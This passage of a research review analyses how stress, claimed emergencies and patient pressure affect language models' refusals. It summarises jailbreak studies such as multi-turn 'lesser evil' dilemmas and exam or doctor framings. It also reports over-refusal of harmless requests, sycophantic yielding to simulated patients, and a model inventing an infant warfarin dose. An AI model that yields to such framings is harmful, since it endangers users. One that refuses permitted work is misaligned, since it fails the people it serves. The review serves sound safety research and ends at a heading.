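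All five stories describe physical danger and have a terrified narrator. Compliance might rise because of the fear, or because violence and injury in the system prompt make a harmful request seem less out of place. A calm report of the same collision would help separate these explanations. In the long versions, the results for the stories and the relaxing texts also overlap somewhat, since the desert patrol story produced less compliance than the highest-scoring relaxing text.

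The effect is small in absolute terms. On average, a model answered about fourteen of the 520 requests after a stressful story and about eight after a neutral one. A regression on the five open-weight models, adjusted for differences between them, compared stressful stories with no system prompt. It gave an odds ratio for stress of only 1.37, with an interval from 1.07 to 1.75.

Kuznetsov and colleagues sent the same requests after every text, which makes the comparison between stories fair. But the 26,000 responses after stressful stories are to only 520 different requests, and a model that answers one of them after the hurricane may well answer it again after the ambush. If a few dozen borderline requests account for most of the extra answers, the large sample is weak evidence of how stress would affect other requests. Statistical tests that treat every response as independent can't detect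 this.

The result is also limited as evidence about emergency framing because the stories are in the system prompt, which a developer normally writes and an ordinary user can't change. The stories contain no request for help and no sign that the answer matters to anyone in danger. The experiment is therefore closer to a test of a model working in an alarming setting, such as a crisis service, than to a test of how it responds when a user pleads an emergency.

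### Scoring a model on an anxiety questionnaire

Kuznetsov and colleagues also tried to measure how strongly each story affected the models, using five questionnaires designed for people. These cover general anxiety (GAD-7), depression (PHQ-9), stress overload (SOSS), anxiety at the present moment (STAI-S) and sense of coherence (SOC-13), a measure of resilience on which a high score means less distress.

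Asking a chatbot how anxious it feels would mostly reveal how its developer trained it to answer. The researchers instead turned each item into a short question followed by a possible answer, and calculated how probable the model considered that answer as a continuation of the text. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each answer carries a weight, positive for a frequent symptom and negative for a rare one, which gives

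item score = Σ wₐ P(a | q)

where q is the question, a is a possible answer and wₐ is its weight. In a simplified case, let "never", "sometimes" and "always" have weights of −1, 0 and 1. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 scores −0.3. If a story changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the score rises to 0.3. The real questionnaires used more answers and several wordings of each item. The researchers averaged over the wordings, added up the items and expressed each total in standard deviations from the mean of all models and conditions. The method needs access to token probabilities, so it covered only the five open-weight models.

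Across the 22 versions of the texts, scores on all five questionnaires correlated with compliance at 0.70 or more in absolute value, with the highest correlation, 0.755, for depression. Kuznetsov and colleagues conclude that the measured state predicts harmful answers. They describe this as an association in the model's output and do not claim that the model feels anything.

The data don't support even that conclusion. A story about a panicking narrator makes anxious continuations more probable in any competent language model, so the scores mainly confirm that the stressful stories read as stressful. The texts also form two groups, one high in both scores and compliance and the other low in both. Anything that distinguishes the groups, including the number of references to injury, would also correlate with compliance.

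Comparing the stressful stories with one another is a better test, and among them higher scores did not go with higher compliance. The correlation with compliance, calculated from the paper's figures for the ten stressful versions, is about −0.1 for both depression and stress overload. For momentary anxiety it is about −0.8, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The long desert patrol story had the highest momentary anxiety score and the lowest compliance of the ten. Ten versions of five stories are too few to show that anxiety reduces compliance, but the results don't suggest that more stressful stories increase it.

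The regressions on individual responses also mostly compare the stressful group with the rest, because they used the questionnaire score in place of the stress label. In these regressions, each additional standard deviation on the depression questionnaire multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.2, after adjusting for differences between models.

### Distress in the user's own message

A later paper, *EmoRSS* (Miao, Ma and colleagues, 2026), found no rise in harmful compliance when the same request followed a distressed sentence instead of a calm one. The researchers wrote 48 pairs of opening sentences with similar structures, such as one in which the user's stomach is at ease and another in which it is knotted with anxiety. A human rater and GPT-4o scored the distressed messages 2.73 points higher for distress on a five-point scale, and neither found that an opening changed the request.

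The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, two of the ten models in FreakOut-LLM. The table compares the calm and distressed versions on the half of the requests the researchers set aside for validation.

| Model and outcome | Calm opening | Distressed opening |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmful requests answered | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful requests answered | 1.56% | 0.52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harmless requests refused | 17.2% | 21.4% |
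| Qwen3-8B, harmless requests refused | 6.3% | 22.9% |

The first two rows can't refute the earlier result because they rest on 128 harmful requests. With that few, the drop in Qwen amounts to one or two answers, and a rise as large as the average in FreakOut-LLM would too. Miao and colleagues also tested a sentence or two from the user, not a long story in the system prompt as Kuznetsov and colleagues did.

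Refusals of harmless requests rose much more clearly, especially in Qwen, where the rate more than tripled. In one case, Qwen agreed to write a short story about a character who uses heroin when the request sounded calm, but refused when it sounded anxious and suggested a health professional or a support group. The control may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because people rarely announce that they are calm before making a request, and doing so might make a model more willing. An unemotional opening would have been a better baseline.

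A model can also fail a distressed user in ways that refusal rates don't measure. Miao and colleagues examined 128 responses per model to harmless requests with distressed openings and counted those that addressed the task. Llama did not address the task in 30 responses and Qwen in 18, including responses that offered only sympathy.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, also found more refusals after negative emotional text. They added short negative prefixes from an earlier study of emotional prompting to requests from HarmBench and two collections that include harmless requests. The prefix that most changed the model's internal state raised refusals by 30%. They don't report separate figures for harmful and harmless requests, so the increase may partly reflect the same excess caution.

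Other experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest one reason why a disaster story and a gloomy sentence could have opposite effects. They found two directions in the models' internal activity, one for valence (how pleasant a text is) and one for arousal (how agitated it is). Artificially increasing arousal in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its refusal rate on HarmBench from 86.5% to 59.5%, and reducing arousal raised it. The negative prefixes moved the model towards unpleasantness but also towards lower arousal. If the ambush and hurricane stories increase arousal, they should weaken refusals.

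The distressed openings in *EmoRSS* don't fit this explanation well. Miao and colleagues wrote them to be unpleasant and agitated, yet the openings made the same Llama model refuse more harmless requests. The words may have failed to raise arousal inside the model, as happened with the prefixes that Sun and colleagues tested, or another effect may have outweighed the effect of arousal. Measuring the same internal directions while the model reads the disaster stories would show whether those stories raise arousal.

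## Claims that lives depend on the restricted answer

A claim that the answer would save lives gives the model a reason to answer, which a deadline or a frightened tone does not. A model that accepts the claim has to weigh the harm people might do with the restricted information against the harm that might come to someone who doesn't get it. Few experiments can show whether models weigh these harms or just respond to the form of the story.

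### A slur to stop a bomb

The first widely shared tests of this kind appeared in early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT launched. On 5 February, Aaron Sibarium, a reporter at the right-wing website Free Beacon, posted a screenshot of a chat in which he asked whether it was morally acceptable to say a racial slur to stop an atomic bomb from detonating. According to *Elon Musk finds it 'concerning'* (Villarreal, 2023), ChatGPT replied that it is "never morally acceptable to utter a racial slur", even in a hypothetical scenario. Musk commented "Concerning" the next day.

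In the scenario, using the slur would do very little harm. As Goforth describes it in *People are mad ChatGPT isn’t falling for their absurd hypotheticals*, nobody would hear the slur, nobody else knew about the bomb, and there was no way to evacuate the area or alert the authorities. Two versions of ChatGPT's answer circulated. Both called the decision difficult and opposed using the slur. One also suggested looking for another way to disarm the bomb, which the question had already ruled out. Goforth's outlet, the Daily Dot, ran its own test and got a similar answer.

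The testers asked ChatGPT for a moral verdict, not the slur itself. ChatGPT gave a verdict, so strictly speaking it refused nothing. A model might help with an act it condemns in the abstract, or decline to help with one it approves of. Days earlier, Gaumond and Wittes (2023) had reported in *It Was Smart for an AI* that ChatGPT kept writing bigoted content despite claiming it wouldn't.

The answers also don't show that language models in general ignore the number of lives at stake. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) tested newer models, including GPT-5, on the trolley problem. Seven of the eight endorsed pulling a lever to divert a runaway trolley from a larger group towards one person, and the eighth declined to choose. When saving the group meant pushing someone into the trolley's path, six rejected it, one declined to choose and only Gemini approved. Most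 of these models favored saving more lives but limited the means they would accept, as people often do. The ChatGPT of 2023 may have had a similar limit on slurs that applied no matter how many lives were at stake.

A single screenshot is weak evidence even about one model. People post the answers that surprise them, and those may be unusual. In Larsen's repeated runs on Llama 3.1 8B, about 18% of the harmful requests clearly got one label in most runs but occasionally got another. A genuine screenshot of one of those exceptions would misrepresent how the model usually responds. The Daily Dot's repeat helps somewhat, but if ChatGPT had rejected the slur only one time in twenty, a single repeat would still have had a 5% chance of matching the screenshots. The published tests also had no version with a smaller bomb or no bomb, so they can't show whether the stakes affected the answers.

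### Harmful requests as the lesser evil

In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to requests that models ought to refuse. They took 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection covering areas such as hacking, physical harm and disinformation. A helper model turned each request into a dilemma in which refusing led to something much worse than the harmful act.

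A second model then presented the dilemma to the model under test and continued the conversation for up to five more rounds, adapting each message to the previous replies. If the tested model refused, the second model asked it to reconsider. The attack ended as soon as a judge model found a harmful response, and the researchers checked the judge's decisions by hand.

In an earlier version of the paper, the success rates on eight models were as follows:

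| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72% |
| Vicuna 13B | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 36% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16% |

The current version gives a similar range, from 14% to 87%.

The table has no column for plain requests because the researchers compared their method mainly with other attacks. In a separate test, they tried 100 requests from another collection on three reasoning models, with and without a dilemma. Success rates rose from 0–6% without a dilemma to 6–46% with one, partly because the dilemma allowed several attempts per request.

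### Separating the stakes from the dialogue

A comparison with another method that takes several turns gives a better estimate of how much the dilemma adds to a long conversation. ActorAttack is one such method. It approaches the harmful topic indirectly through related subjects and uses no dilemma. Chua and colleagues also tested logical appeal, one of the forty persuasion techniques from Zeng and colleagues, in a single message. The table averages their figures over four models for each collection of requests.

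| Request collection | Logical appeal, one message | Several turns, no dilemma | Several turns with a dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 12.0 | 31.0 | 77.0 |
| HarmBench (sample) | 21.5 | 71.0 | 82.5 |
| AdvBench (sample) | 44.1 | 68.4 | 76.9 |
| CLAS 2024 competition | 49.2 | 43.4 | 82.5 |

The JailbreakBench row comes from the earlier version of the paper. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o, GLM-4-Plus and DeepSeek-V3, with Qwen 2.5 7B replacing DeepSeek-V3 in the last row. The first two rows give percentages of requests, and the last two give average harmfulness scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

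The dilemma method beats the other multi-turn method by margins ranging from about 9 points on AdvBench to 46 on JailbreakBench. On HarmBench, it scores 61 points higher than a single persuasive message, but conversation without a dilemma accounts for 49.5 of those points. On the competition requests, conversation without a dilemma accounts for none of the gap. These figures therefore don't support a general estimate of the dilemma's contribution. In the current version of the paper, a multi-turn method without a dilemma outperforms the dilemma method on four of the eight models, which weakens the case for a large contribution.

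The claim that lives are at stake is only one part of the dilemma, which also includes a fictional character, a forced choice between two options and an invitation to argue for one of them. The current version of the paper compares dilemmas based on four ethical theories, which emphasise total welfare, duty, care for particular people and good character. All four had similar success rates. The printed example of a character dilemma is about a public figure's integrity and mentions no threat to anyone's life. If such dilemmas work as well as those about mass casualties, the high stakes may matter less than the format.

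Persistence has a separate but limited effect. Chua and colleagues took 30 requests that GPT-4o had resisted and extended the conversations to as many as ten rounds. Some of the requests then succeeded, mostly in the early extra rounds, and later rounds added few successes.

Two further conditions would separate the effect of the stakes from the effect of the conversation. The first would present the same dilemma in a single message with no follow-up. The second would keep the full conversation, with the same character, choice and number of attempts, but replace the catastrophe with a trivial consequence. None of the comparisons in the table includes either condition.

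### Do more lives make a difference?

A model that weighs the harm of answering against the harm of refusing should comply more often in a larger emergency than in a smaller one, at least up to a point. If it responds only to the presence of a rescue story, claiming that one life is at stake should raise compliance about as much as claiming that a million are. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that varied the number of lives at stake, or how close death was, while keeping the restricted request the same.

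The closest study, *MortalMATH* (Lanzeray, Meilliez and colleagues, 2026), uses 150 scenarios in which a user asks for help with algebra while describing increasingly life-threatening emergencies, such as the symptoms of a stroke. The emergency is a reason to stop the algebra and tell the user to get help. General-purpose models such as Llama 3.1 did so, while some reasoning models still completed the algebra more than 95% of the time. The study shows that models can respond very differently to a described danger. It doesn't test whether they would break a safety rule to save a life, because algebra help is harmless and wouldn't save anyone.

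Chua and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that models don't simply minimise deaths. The tested models often picked the harmful option, but they sometimes refused even when refusing would cause more deaths in the scenario. The attacking model could often reverse a refusal by repeating the request, which suggests that the stated consequences had not decided it. The method also worked poorly for acts that almost everyone condemns, such as the sexual exploitation of children, where no story made the act look like a lesser evil. A rule against certain acts would explain that failure better than a comparison of consequences would.

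*Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Apocalyptic Scenario" Tactic* is a 2025 disclosure from 0DIN, a network that Mozilla founded to reward reports of security flaws. It reports scores between 32 and 86 for seven models on an illegal-drug test under an apocalyptic framing. It gives no scores for the unframed request, so the results show little about the framing's effect.

### The case for believing the user

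Refusing is not automatically the safe choice. If somebody will die without the answer, the refusal contributes to the death, and a model that ignores this has left one of the two harms out of account. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real and the answer would help, B the harm that the answer would then prevent, and C the average harm from answering when the claim is false. Answering does more good than harm when

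pB > (1 − p)C

or, equivalently, when p > C/(B + C). If B is a death and C is a hundredth as bad, a chance of about 1% that the claim is true is enough. C may well be small, because a determined person can find many restricted answers in a textbook.

People who take emergency calls already reason this way. They act on a stranger's word because people would die if they checked it first, while a false call usually wastes only time. Refusal also hurts honest users most, because someone beside a dying person can't wait until tomorrow to try another wording or source, as a liar can.

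The slur scenario is an extreme version of this argument. If nobody can hear the slur, C is close to zero, and even a tiny chance of saving millions of people would justify saying it. VICE's *Conservatives Are Obsessed With Getting ChatGPT to Say the N-Word* argues that a computer will never be in a position to stop a nuclear war by saying a slur, which would make p zero and the size of B irrelevant.

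### The case against believing the user

The calculation treats p as fixed, but p depends on how the model responds. Suppose 1,000 people ask for the same dangerous procedure, and five of them face a real emergency and mention it. As long as mentioning an emergency has no effect, the other 995 have no reason to invent one, so nearly every such claim is true. Once the claim starts to work, the other 995 can easily add it. If they all do, the share of true claims falls to 0.5%, below the threshold of about 1% in the earlier example. The same model answers everyone and its behaviour soon becomes known, so a developer can't judge each claim in isolation.

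The user also chooses how many lives to claim are at stake. If the model multiplies that number by a fixed probability, a user can outweigh any risk by claiming enough lives. Philosophers call a version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger obtains money by promising an enormous reward. To resist it, the model has to treat larger claims as less probable, and a story about saving a million people through a chatbot is much less probable than one about a sick relative.

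Even in a true emergency, the restricted part of an answer is rarely necessary. Someone who has inhaled a toxic gas needs fresh air and medical treatment, and instructions for producing the gas would not help. A model can give first-aid advice to everyone without deciding who is telling the truth. But if an experiment measures only whether the model gave the restricted content, this useful response would count as a refusal.

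Both arguments depend on C, the harm done when the claim is false. If only 0.5% of claims are true, answering is still worthwhile when C is less than about a two-hundredth of B, the benefit of answering when the claim is true. This could be the case for information about medicine doses. With instructions for a chemical weapon, C is also measured in deaths, and the argument for believing an unverified claim largely fails. Any written rule for claimed emergencies has to draw a line somewhere between these cases.

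A claimed emergency would deserve more weight if it were verified. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) put a note before each of 754 harmful prompts saying that a supervisor had authorised the action. It kept the prompts the same and marked the note as unverified, marked it as verified or left it unmarked. Replacing the supervisor's authorisation with an emergency would test whether models give an unverified emergency less weight than a verified one.

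*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested a wider range of reasons for helping, using 18 model configurations and requests for help with breaking a rule. Models gave usable help in 24.6% of cases where the rule was unjust, illegitimate or badly applied, or where the user had a strong reason for an exception, such as urgency. They did so in 4.2% of cases where the rule was fair and no such reason applied. Models often discussed the user's reason and declined anyway, although human reviewers found that the model grading the responses overstated how often this happened.

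The reason made much more difference when the help itself was not dangerous. The gap between justified and unjustified requests was 33.3 percentage points in those cases, compared with 9.2 points when helping required potentially dangerous knowledge, such as how to break into a computer system. This is roughly how models should behave according to the argument about C, although the two groups of requests may have differed in other ways. Models withheld help 59.6% of the time even when the reason was good and the help was not dangerous.

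## Medical requests under urgency and patient pressure

In medicine, an emergency claim can change which answer is right. If a parent asks how much of an adult sedative to give a baby who is having a seizure, the model should withhold the dose but tell the parent to call an ambulance. A judge that checks only for the dose will wrongly score this answer as a plain refusal, and one that flags any medical instruction will wrongly score it as compliance.

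Unsafe compliance here means giving a dose, diagnosis or prescription the model should withhold, agreeing to treatment the patient doesn't need, or telling someone with dangerous symptoms to stay at home. Appropriate first aid is advice the model may give to anyone, such as to call an ambulance. A model can also underreact, as some reasoning models in *MortalMATH* did when they kept doing algebra while the user described a stroke, or overreact by sending a healthy person to hospital. Medical studies often combine several of these outcomes in one failure rate.

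### Time pressure that leaves the medical facts alone

Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) ran a large automated audit in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*. They used language models to alter health questions, with time pressure among other methods, until the model under test made a mistake. The open-ended questions came from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations that OpenAI built with 262 physicians. Each conversation comes with criteria for a good answer, such as referring the user to an emergency department or not prescribing antibiotics. Two physicians on the team kept only the criteria with a clear pass or fail, which left 192 conversations.

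The test ran in three steps:

1. The model answered the original question, and GPT-4.1 marked which criteria the answer met.
2. The attacking model, OpenAI's o3, chose one of those criteria and altered the user's message to make the model break it.
3. The model answered the altered message. If the new answer broke the chosen criterion, the attack had succeeded.

The attacker had three tools: adding an irrelevant story, replacing a measurement with an impossible one, and applying psychological pressure, which Pan and colleagues call cognitive bait. Cognitive bait covers appeals to authority, confident false claims, emotional pressure and convenience. Time pressure counts as convenience, and the attacker's instructions give examples such as a pharmacy about to close, a waiting taxi or an online form that will soon lock. The attacker could combine up to three kinds of pressure in one message.

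The rules for this tool suit a test of urgency. The attacker had to keep the user's text intact and could add only one to three short sentences, with no new symptoms, test results, drugs or doses. A closing pharmacy doesn't affect whether a cold needs antibiotics, so a model that recommends them because of the closing time is making a mistake. The rules also exclude most emergency framings. The attacker could say the user feared losing a job or disappointing the family, but couldn't invent a medical danger.

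### A failure rate that covers more than urgency

The six models with the best initial scores broke the chosen criterion in 76% of cases on average, and each did so in more than 70%. The differences between them could be due to chance (p = 0.43). When Pan and colleagues ran the whole test three times on three models, the average failure rates were 71.5% for o3, 76.4% for MedGemma-27B (a medical model from Google), and 81.1% for Qwen3-32B.

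These figures don't show how much a deadline contributes to the failures. The researchers report failures by tool, which pools time pressure with false claims, senior doctors' opinions and distress. Even a separate figure for deadlines would be hard to interpret, because the attacker often had reason to add another kind of pressure to the same message.

The test also never repeats the unchanged question, so some failures may be chance changes that would have happened without pressure. Setting the temperature to zero reduces this problem, but o3 doesn't allow that setting. The attacker also looked for the criterion that seemed easiest to overturn, so a user who is merely in a hurry would probably cause fewer failures.

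Not every failure puts someone at risk. In one published example, Gemini 2.5 Pro told a user that a daily dose of vitamin D was probably safe. The attacker then mentioned a coworker's aunt who had fallen ill while taking the supplement, and the model advised the user not to start without seeing a doctor. This counted as a failure because the criterion required the model to call the dose adequate. In another example, o3 failed because it added details to a clinical note beyond those the user had supplied.

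An attacker can also use urgency to try to make a model too cautious. One worked example in the attacker's instructions combines a closing emergency centre with a frightening message from an acquaintance to try to make the model send a mildly unhappy new mother to emergency care she doesn't need. A successful attack of this kind counts the same as one that gets the model to recommend unnecessary antibiotics, so a single failure rate can't show whether time pressure makes models more permissive or more cautious.

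### The larger figures from the same audit

The audit's best-known result, that 94% of initially correct answers became wrong, comes from a different test. Pan and colleagues gave sixteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and others questions from MedQA, a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam. The attacker had up to five rounds per question and could, for instance, ask which answer was *not* correct. The most resistant model, o4-mini, still failed on 69% of the questions. For this test, the paper lists psychological cues such as colleagues' opinions and fear of lawsuits, but no deadline, so the result is not evidence about urgency.

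A further test isolated the patient's emotional tone somewhat better. It used 415 multiple-choice questions on matters such as triage, risk and treatment. The attacker had the patient's words rewritten to sound angry, assertive, anxious, depressed or optimistic, choosing the tone that seemed most likely to change the model's answer. The answer changed in 24.1% of cases, about as often as when the attacker altered the patient's social identity (24.0%) or language and style (23.9%).

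Emotion therefore had no more effect than other changes to how the patient came across. The test had no neutral rewrite, so some of the 24.1% may come from rewording alone. The figure also covers changes in either direction, so an anxious patient who received more urgent care would count the same as one who received less urgent care. Adding one sentence that appealed to a common bias, such as trust in a senior doctor, changed 81.1% of answers, but those sentences didn't include deadlines either.

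### Simulated patients who want unneeded treatment

In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested patients' fear as a separate tactic. They simulated emergency-care visits in which a patient asks for something that medical guidelines advise against: opioids for uncomplicated back pain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or a CT scan for a typical migraine. None of the patients had warning signs of a dangerous condition, so agreeing to the request was always wrong.

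Each of 19 models played the doctor, with the relevant guideline in its instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patient and kept asking for the treatment through ten exchanges. The researchers ran five conversations for each combination of model, request and tactic, or 1,425 in all. Three judge models read every conversation and decided by majority whether the doctor had given in. Two physicians labelled 95 conversations, and each agreed almost perfectly with the judges on that question (kappa of 0.957 and 0.936).

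The patients used one of five tactics: expressing fear of a catastrophe such as a brain tumour, telling stories about other people who had received the treatment, challenging the doctor's judgment, citing supposed studies, or acting as though the matter were already settled. None of these tactics is simply a deadline. Acting as though the matter were settled comes closest, because the patient in the published example insists on a solution that day. This tactic had the lowest success rate, at 35.1% of visits, compared with 35.8% for stories about other people.

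| Tactic | All requests | Opioids | Antibiotics | CT scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 36.1% | 22.1% | 35.8% | 50.5% |
| Persistence and challenge | 35.4% | 31.6% | 34.7% | 40.0% |
| Citations | 39.3% | 34.7% | 41.1% | 42.1% |

The paper's text gives the totals and some of the figures for individual requests, and the others follow from its totals and ranges.

### Fear did no better than persistence or citations

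Across all requests, the fear tactic succeeded 0.7 percentage points more often than persistence and 3.2 points less often than citations. Neither difference is statistically significant. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 15 points or more, so it could have missed a moderate advantage for one tactic.

Although the five tactics had similar success rates overall, fear had the highest rate for CT scans and the lowest for opioids. This may be because a scan directly addresses the fear of a brain tumour, while an opioid doesn't reassure patients about the cause of their back pain. But each of these rates is based on only 95 visits, so gaps of 10 to 13 percentage points between them could be due to chance.

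The five tactics may have had similar success rates because every simulated patient was persistent. Peng and colleagues told all of them to reject refusals and return to the request. The "fear" condition therefore combined fear with persistence, while the "persistence" condition also included open criticism of the doctor. A patient who expressed fear once and accepted the answer might have had much less effect.

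The doctor's instructions described reducing anxiety as important, although it had to be balanced against sound medical advice. A model playing the doctor may therefore have ordered a scan for a frightened patient partly because it had been told to care about the patient's worry. Testing without that instruction would give a better estimate of the effect of fear alone.

The study also lacks visits without pressure. Mistral Medium 3.1 gave in during all 75 of its visits, but it might have agreed to a single polite request. Results varied far more by model than by tactic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 mini never gave in. GPT-5 gave in during 17.3% of its visits, all of them about CT scans, and it agreed in 52% of the CT visits.

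Peng and colleagues distinguished good refusals from poor ones. To count as appropriate, a refusal had to address the patient's concern and offer an explanation, another treatment or advice on when to seek further help. The judges rated about 63% of all visits as appropriate refusals, which is nearly every visit in which the model didn't give in. In the sample of 95 conversations, the physicians rated 49.5% and 44.2% as appropriate refusals, compared with 55.8% for the judges. The physicians also found evasive answers in 5.3% and 10.5% of these conversations, while the judges' majority vote found none. By the physicians' ratings, some models withheld the unneeded treatment but gave the patient little useful guidance.

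### Repeated pressure without urgency

Much larger shifts can occur when a user argues without mentioning a deadline or a danger. For *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) wrote 600 conversations in which a user holds an unsafe medical belief and tries to get the model to endorse it. Each conversation has five user messages, written in advance and sent in the same order. A physician reviewed the safe position for every case. The researchers tested 20 model configurations under four sets of instructions, producing 240,000 answers.

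| User's message | Unsafe agreement |
|---|---|
| First question, no added pressure | 5.9% |
| Appeal to the user's own experience | 58.5% |
| Appeal to friends and family | 39.0% |
| Appeal to articles, videos or posts | 73.4% |
| Direct demand for agreement | 75.7% |

The models usually gave the safe answer at first, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of the later failures. In more than half of all conversations, the first unsafe answer came in reply to the second message, in which the user said that the same behaviour had caused no trouble before.

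Because the messages came in a fixed order, the strength of each kind of pressure can't be measured separately. A demand for agreement might have little effect as an opening message but much more after three rounds of argument. The drop at the third message shows that the number of rounds isn't the only influence. However, the drop is less reassuring than it looks, because the share of unclear answers, which neither supported nor rejected the belief, reached 46.3% at that point.

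Unsafe agreement rose by 53 points after a follow-up message that contained no deadline, so a study of urgency that adds a deadline in a second message needs a control with an ordinary second message.

In one group of MedPRESS cases, the user describes symptoms that need medical attention but wants to stay at home, which is almost the reverse of an emergency framing. Unsafe agreement was highest in this group, at 55.5%, compared with 50.4% for questions about self-care and about 46% for requests for medication. A model that tends to accept the user's view of the danger might give restricted information to someone who invents an emergency and also falsely reassure someone who is having a real one.

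Joy and Farhan found that explicitly instructing the model not to yield to the user lowered unsafe agreement from 58.0% to 43.9% in conversations where the model had no assigned persona.

The judge, Qwen3-32B, was also one of the tested models. It agreed well with two human annotators on 500 answers, but all of these came from MedGemma-27B. The judge labelled an answer as unsafe if it contained warnings but still gave practical support for the user's belief. That rule applies to answers that mention a risk and then explain how to take it. It might also apply to an answer that urges a reluctant user to go to hospital and then lists the signs to watch for if they refuse, which many doctors would consider good advice.

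### An order to answer, tested on MedGemma

Buskila (2026), in *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B*, compared the model's answers to medical questions asked with and without short additions. Google's published guidance for this small open-weight medical model rules out exact doses, definite diagnoses and prescriptions. Buskila wrote 50 questions for each of five restricted topics and sent every version of each question three times, for a total of 4,500 answers.

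One addition stated bluntly that the model must answer. It is insistent but mentions no deadline or danger, so it only loosely resembles an urgency framing. Another presented the question as part of a medical exam. A third claimed that the user's doctor had already given an unsafe instruction and asked whether the model agreed. The table shows how often the main judge found that the model had given the restricted content.

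| Topic | No addition | Must answer | Exam question | Doctor's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 32.9% | 48.0% | 84.0% | 59.3% |
| Dose | 17.3% | 19.3% | 71.3% | 36.0% |
| Treatment | 5.3% | 4.0% | 18.0% | 47.3% |
| Drug interactions | 87.3% | 89.3% | 91.3% | 50.7% |
| Skipping emergency care | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 25.3% |
| All topics | 29.0% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 43.7% |

The order to answer raised compliance by 3.1 points, but the evidence for this effect is borderline. The rise was not significant in a test that compared the same questions with and without the order (p = 0.098 after correction for multiple tests), while a regression on the individual answers gave p = 0.034 without correction. Nearly all of the rise came from questions about diagnosis, where compliance increased by about 15 points, compared with changes of 2 points or less in the other four topics. The small overall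 effect resembles the weak effect of time-pressure prefixes on general harmful requests in some models.

The exam framing raised compliance by 24.0 points and the doctor's opinion framing by 14.7. Unlike insistence, an exam gives the model an apparently harmless reason to answer. The doctor framing adds authority, but it also includes a specific unsafe instruction for the model to judge. On drug interactions, this framing lowered compliance by 37 points, possibly because asking for the model's opinion invited it to disagree.

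### Correct warnings counted as failures

An answer about drug interactions counted as compliance if it gave a definite verdict on whether two drugs were safe together, even if the verdict was correct. The high rates in this category therefore don't mean that MedGemma usually gave dangerous advice. In one example, the user asked about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner. The model replied that this is generally unsafe without consulting a doctor. This answer broke Google's rule and counted as a successful attack, even though it protected the user.

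Buskila acknowledges that the success rate measures policy breaches, not harm. This distinction affects how the framings compare. Without the questions on drug interactions, the baseline falls from 29.0% to 14.4%. The exam framing then adds about 29 points and the doctor's opinion about 28, so the two become almost equally effective. The order to answer still adds only about 3.

Some of the other failures were much more serious. Under the exam framing, MedGemma made up a warfarin dose for a six-month-old baby. In a single success rate, that answer has the same weight as the correct warning about ibuprofen.

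### The "emergency" category is not an emergency framing

The questions in Buskila's "emergency" category describe dangerous symptoms, such as a seizure that has lasted more than five minutes, and ask whether the person can stay at home. Buskila counts an answer as compliance if it says the person can skip emergency care. The model complied in 4.7% of answers across all versions of the questions.

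Every version of the question, including the baseline, describes the danger. The low rate therefore shows that MedGemma usually told people with alarming symptoms to get help. It doesn't measure how the model would respond if someone claimed an emergency when requesting a restricted dose.

The doctor's opinion had its most worrying effect in this category, raising unsafe advice from 2.0% to 25.3%. In one example, MedGemma endorsed staying at home after a prolonged seizure because the user's doctor had supposedly recommended it. The user had not asked for restricted information, and the harm came from the model withdrawing its advice to seek urgent care. Counting refusals would miss this failure if every reassuring medical answer were classed as help.

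### Three judges, three different rates

Buskila labelled every answer with three automated judges. The main one was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which followed written instructions. The second searched for set patterns, such as a number followed by a dose unit, and the third was a classifier trained to decide whether one text implies another. All three agreed on only 36.1% of the answers, and Fleiss' kappa, the counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, was 0.26.

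| Judge | No addition | Must answer | Exam question | Doctor's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 29.0% | 32.1% | 53.1% | 43.7% |
| Pattern search | 12.9% | 16.1% | 33.3% | 7.5% |
| Implication classifier | 6.0% | 4.7% | 9.9% | 10.8% |

Buskila argues that the success rates depend on the judge but that the order of the framings does not. The study compared six conditions, including an exam framing, a doctor's opinion, a repeated question and an instruction to ignore prior knowledge. The exam framing did rank first or second with every judge, but the rank of the doctor's opinion changed with the judge. It was second with gpt-oss-20b, last with the pattern search and first with the classifier.

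With the order to answer, compliance rose by about 3 points according to two judges' labels and fell by 1.3 points according to the third's. Buskila compared the judges with one another but not with human labels, so the study can't establish which is right.

The labels also don't account for first aid. The main judge's instructions define a refusal as an answer that declines and redirects the user to a clinician. A curt suggestion to ask a doctor and clear instructions to call an ambulance at once would both count as refusals, although only the second would help someone in an emergency.

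## Cyber and hazardous-chemistry tasks under deadline

Most of the evidence on deadlines in cybersecurity and hazardous chemistry concerns agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools. An agent under a deadline may break a rule to finish its work, even though nobody has asked it for restricted information. There is less evidence from ordinary chat requests. In cybersecurity, that evidence mostly concerns users who say they are authorised, and in chemistry it concerns drug synthesis.

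### A safe tool that always fails

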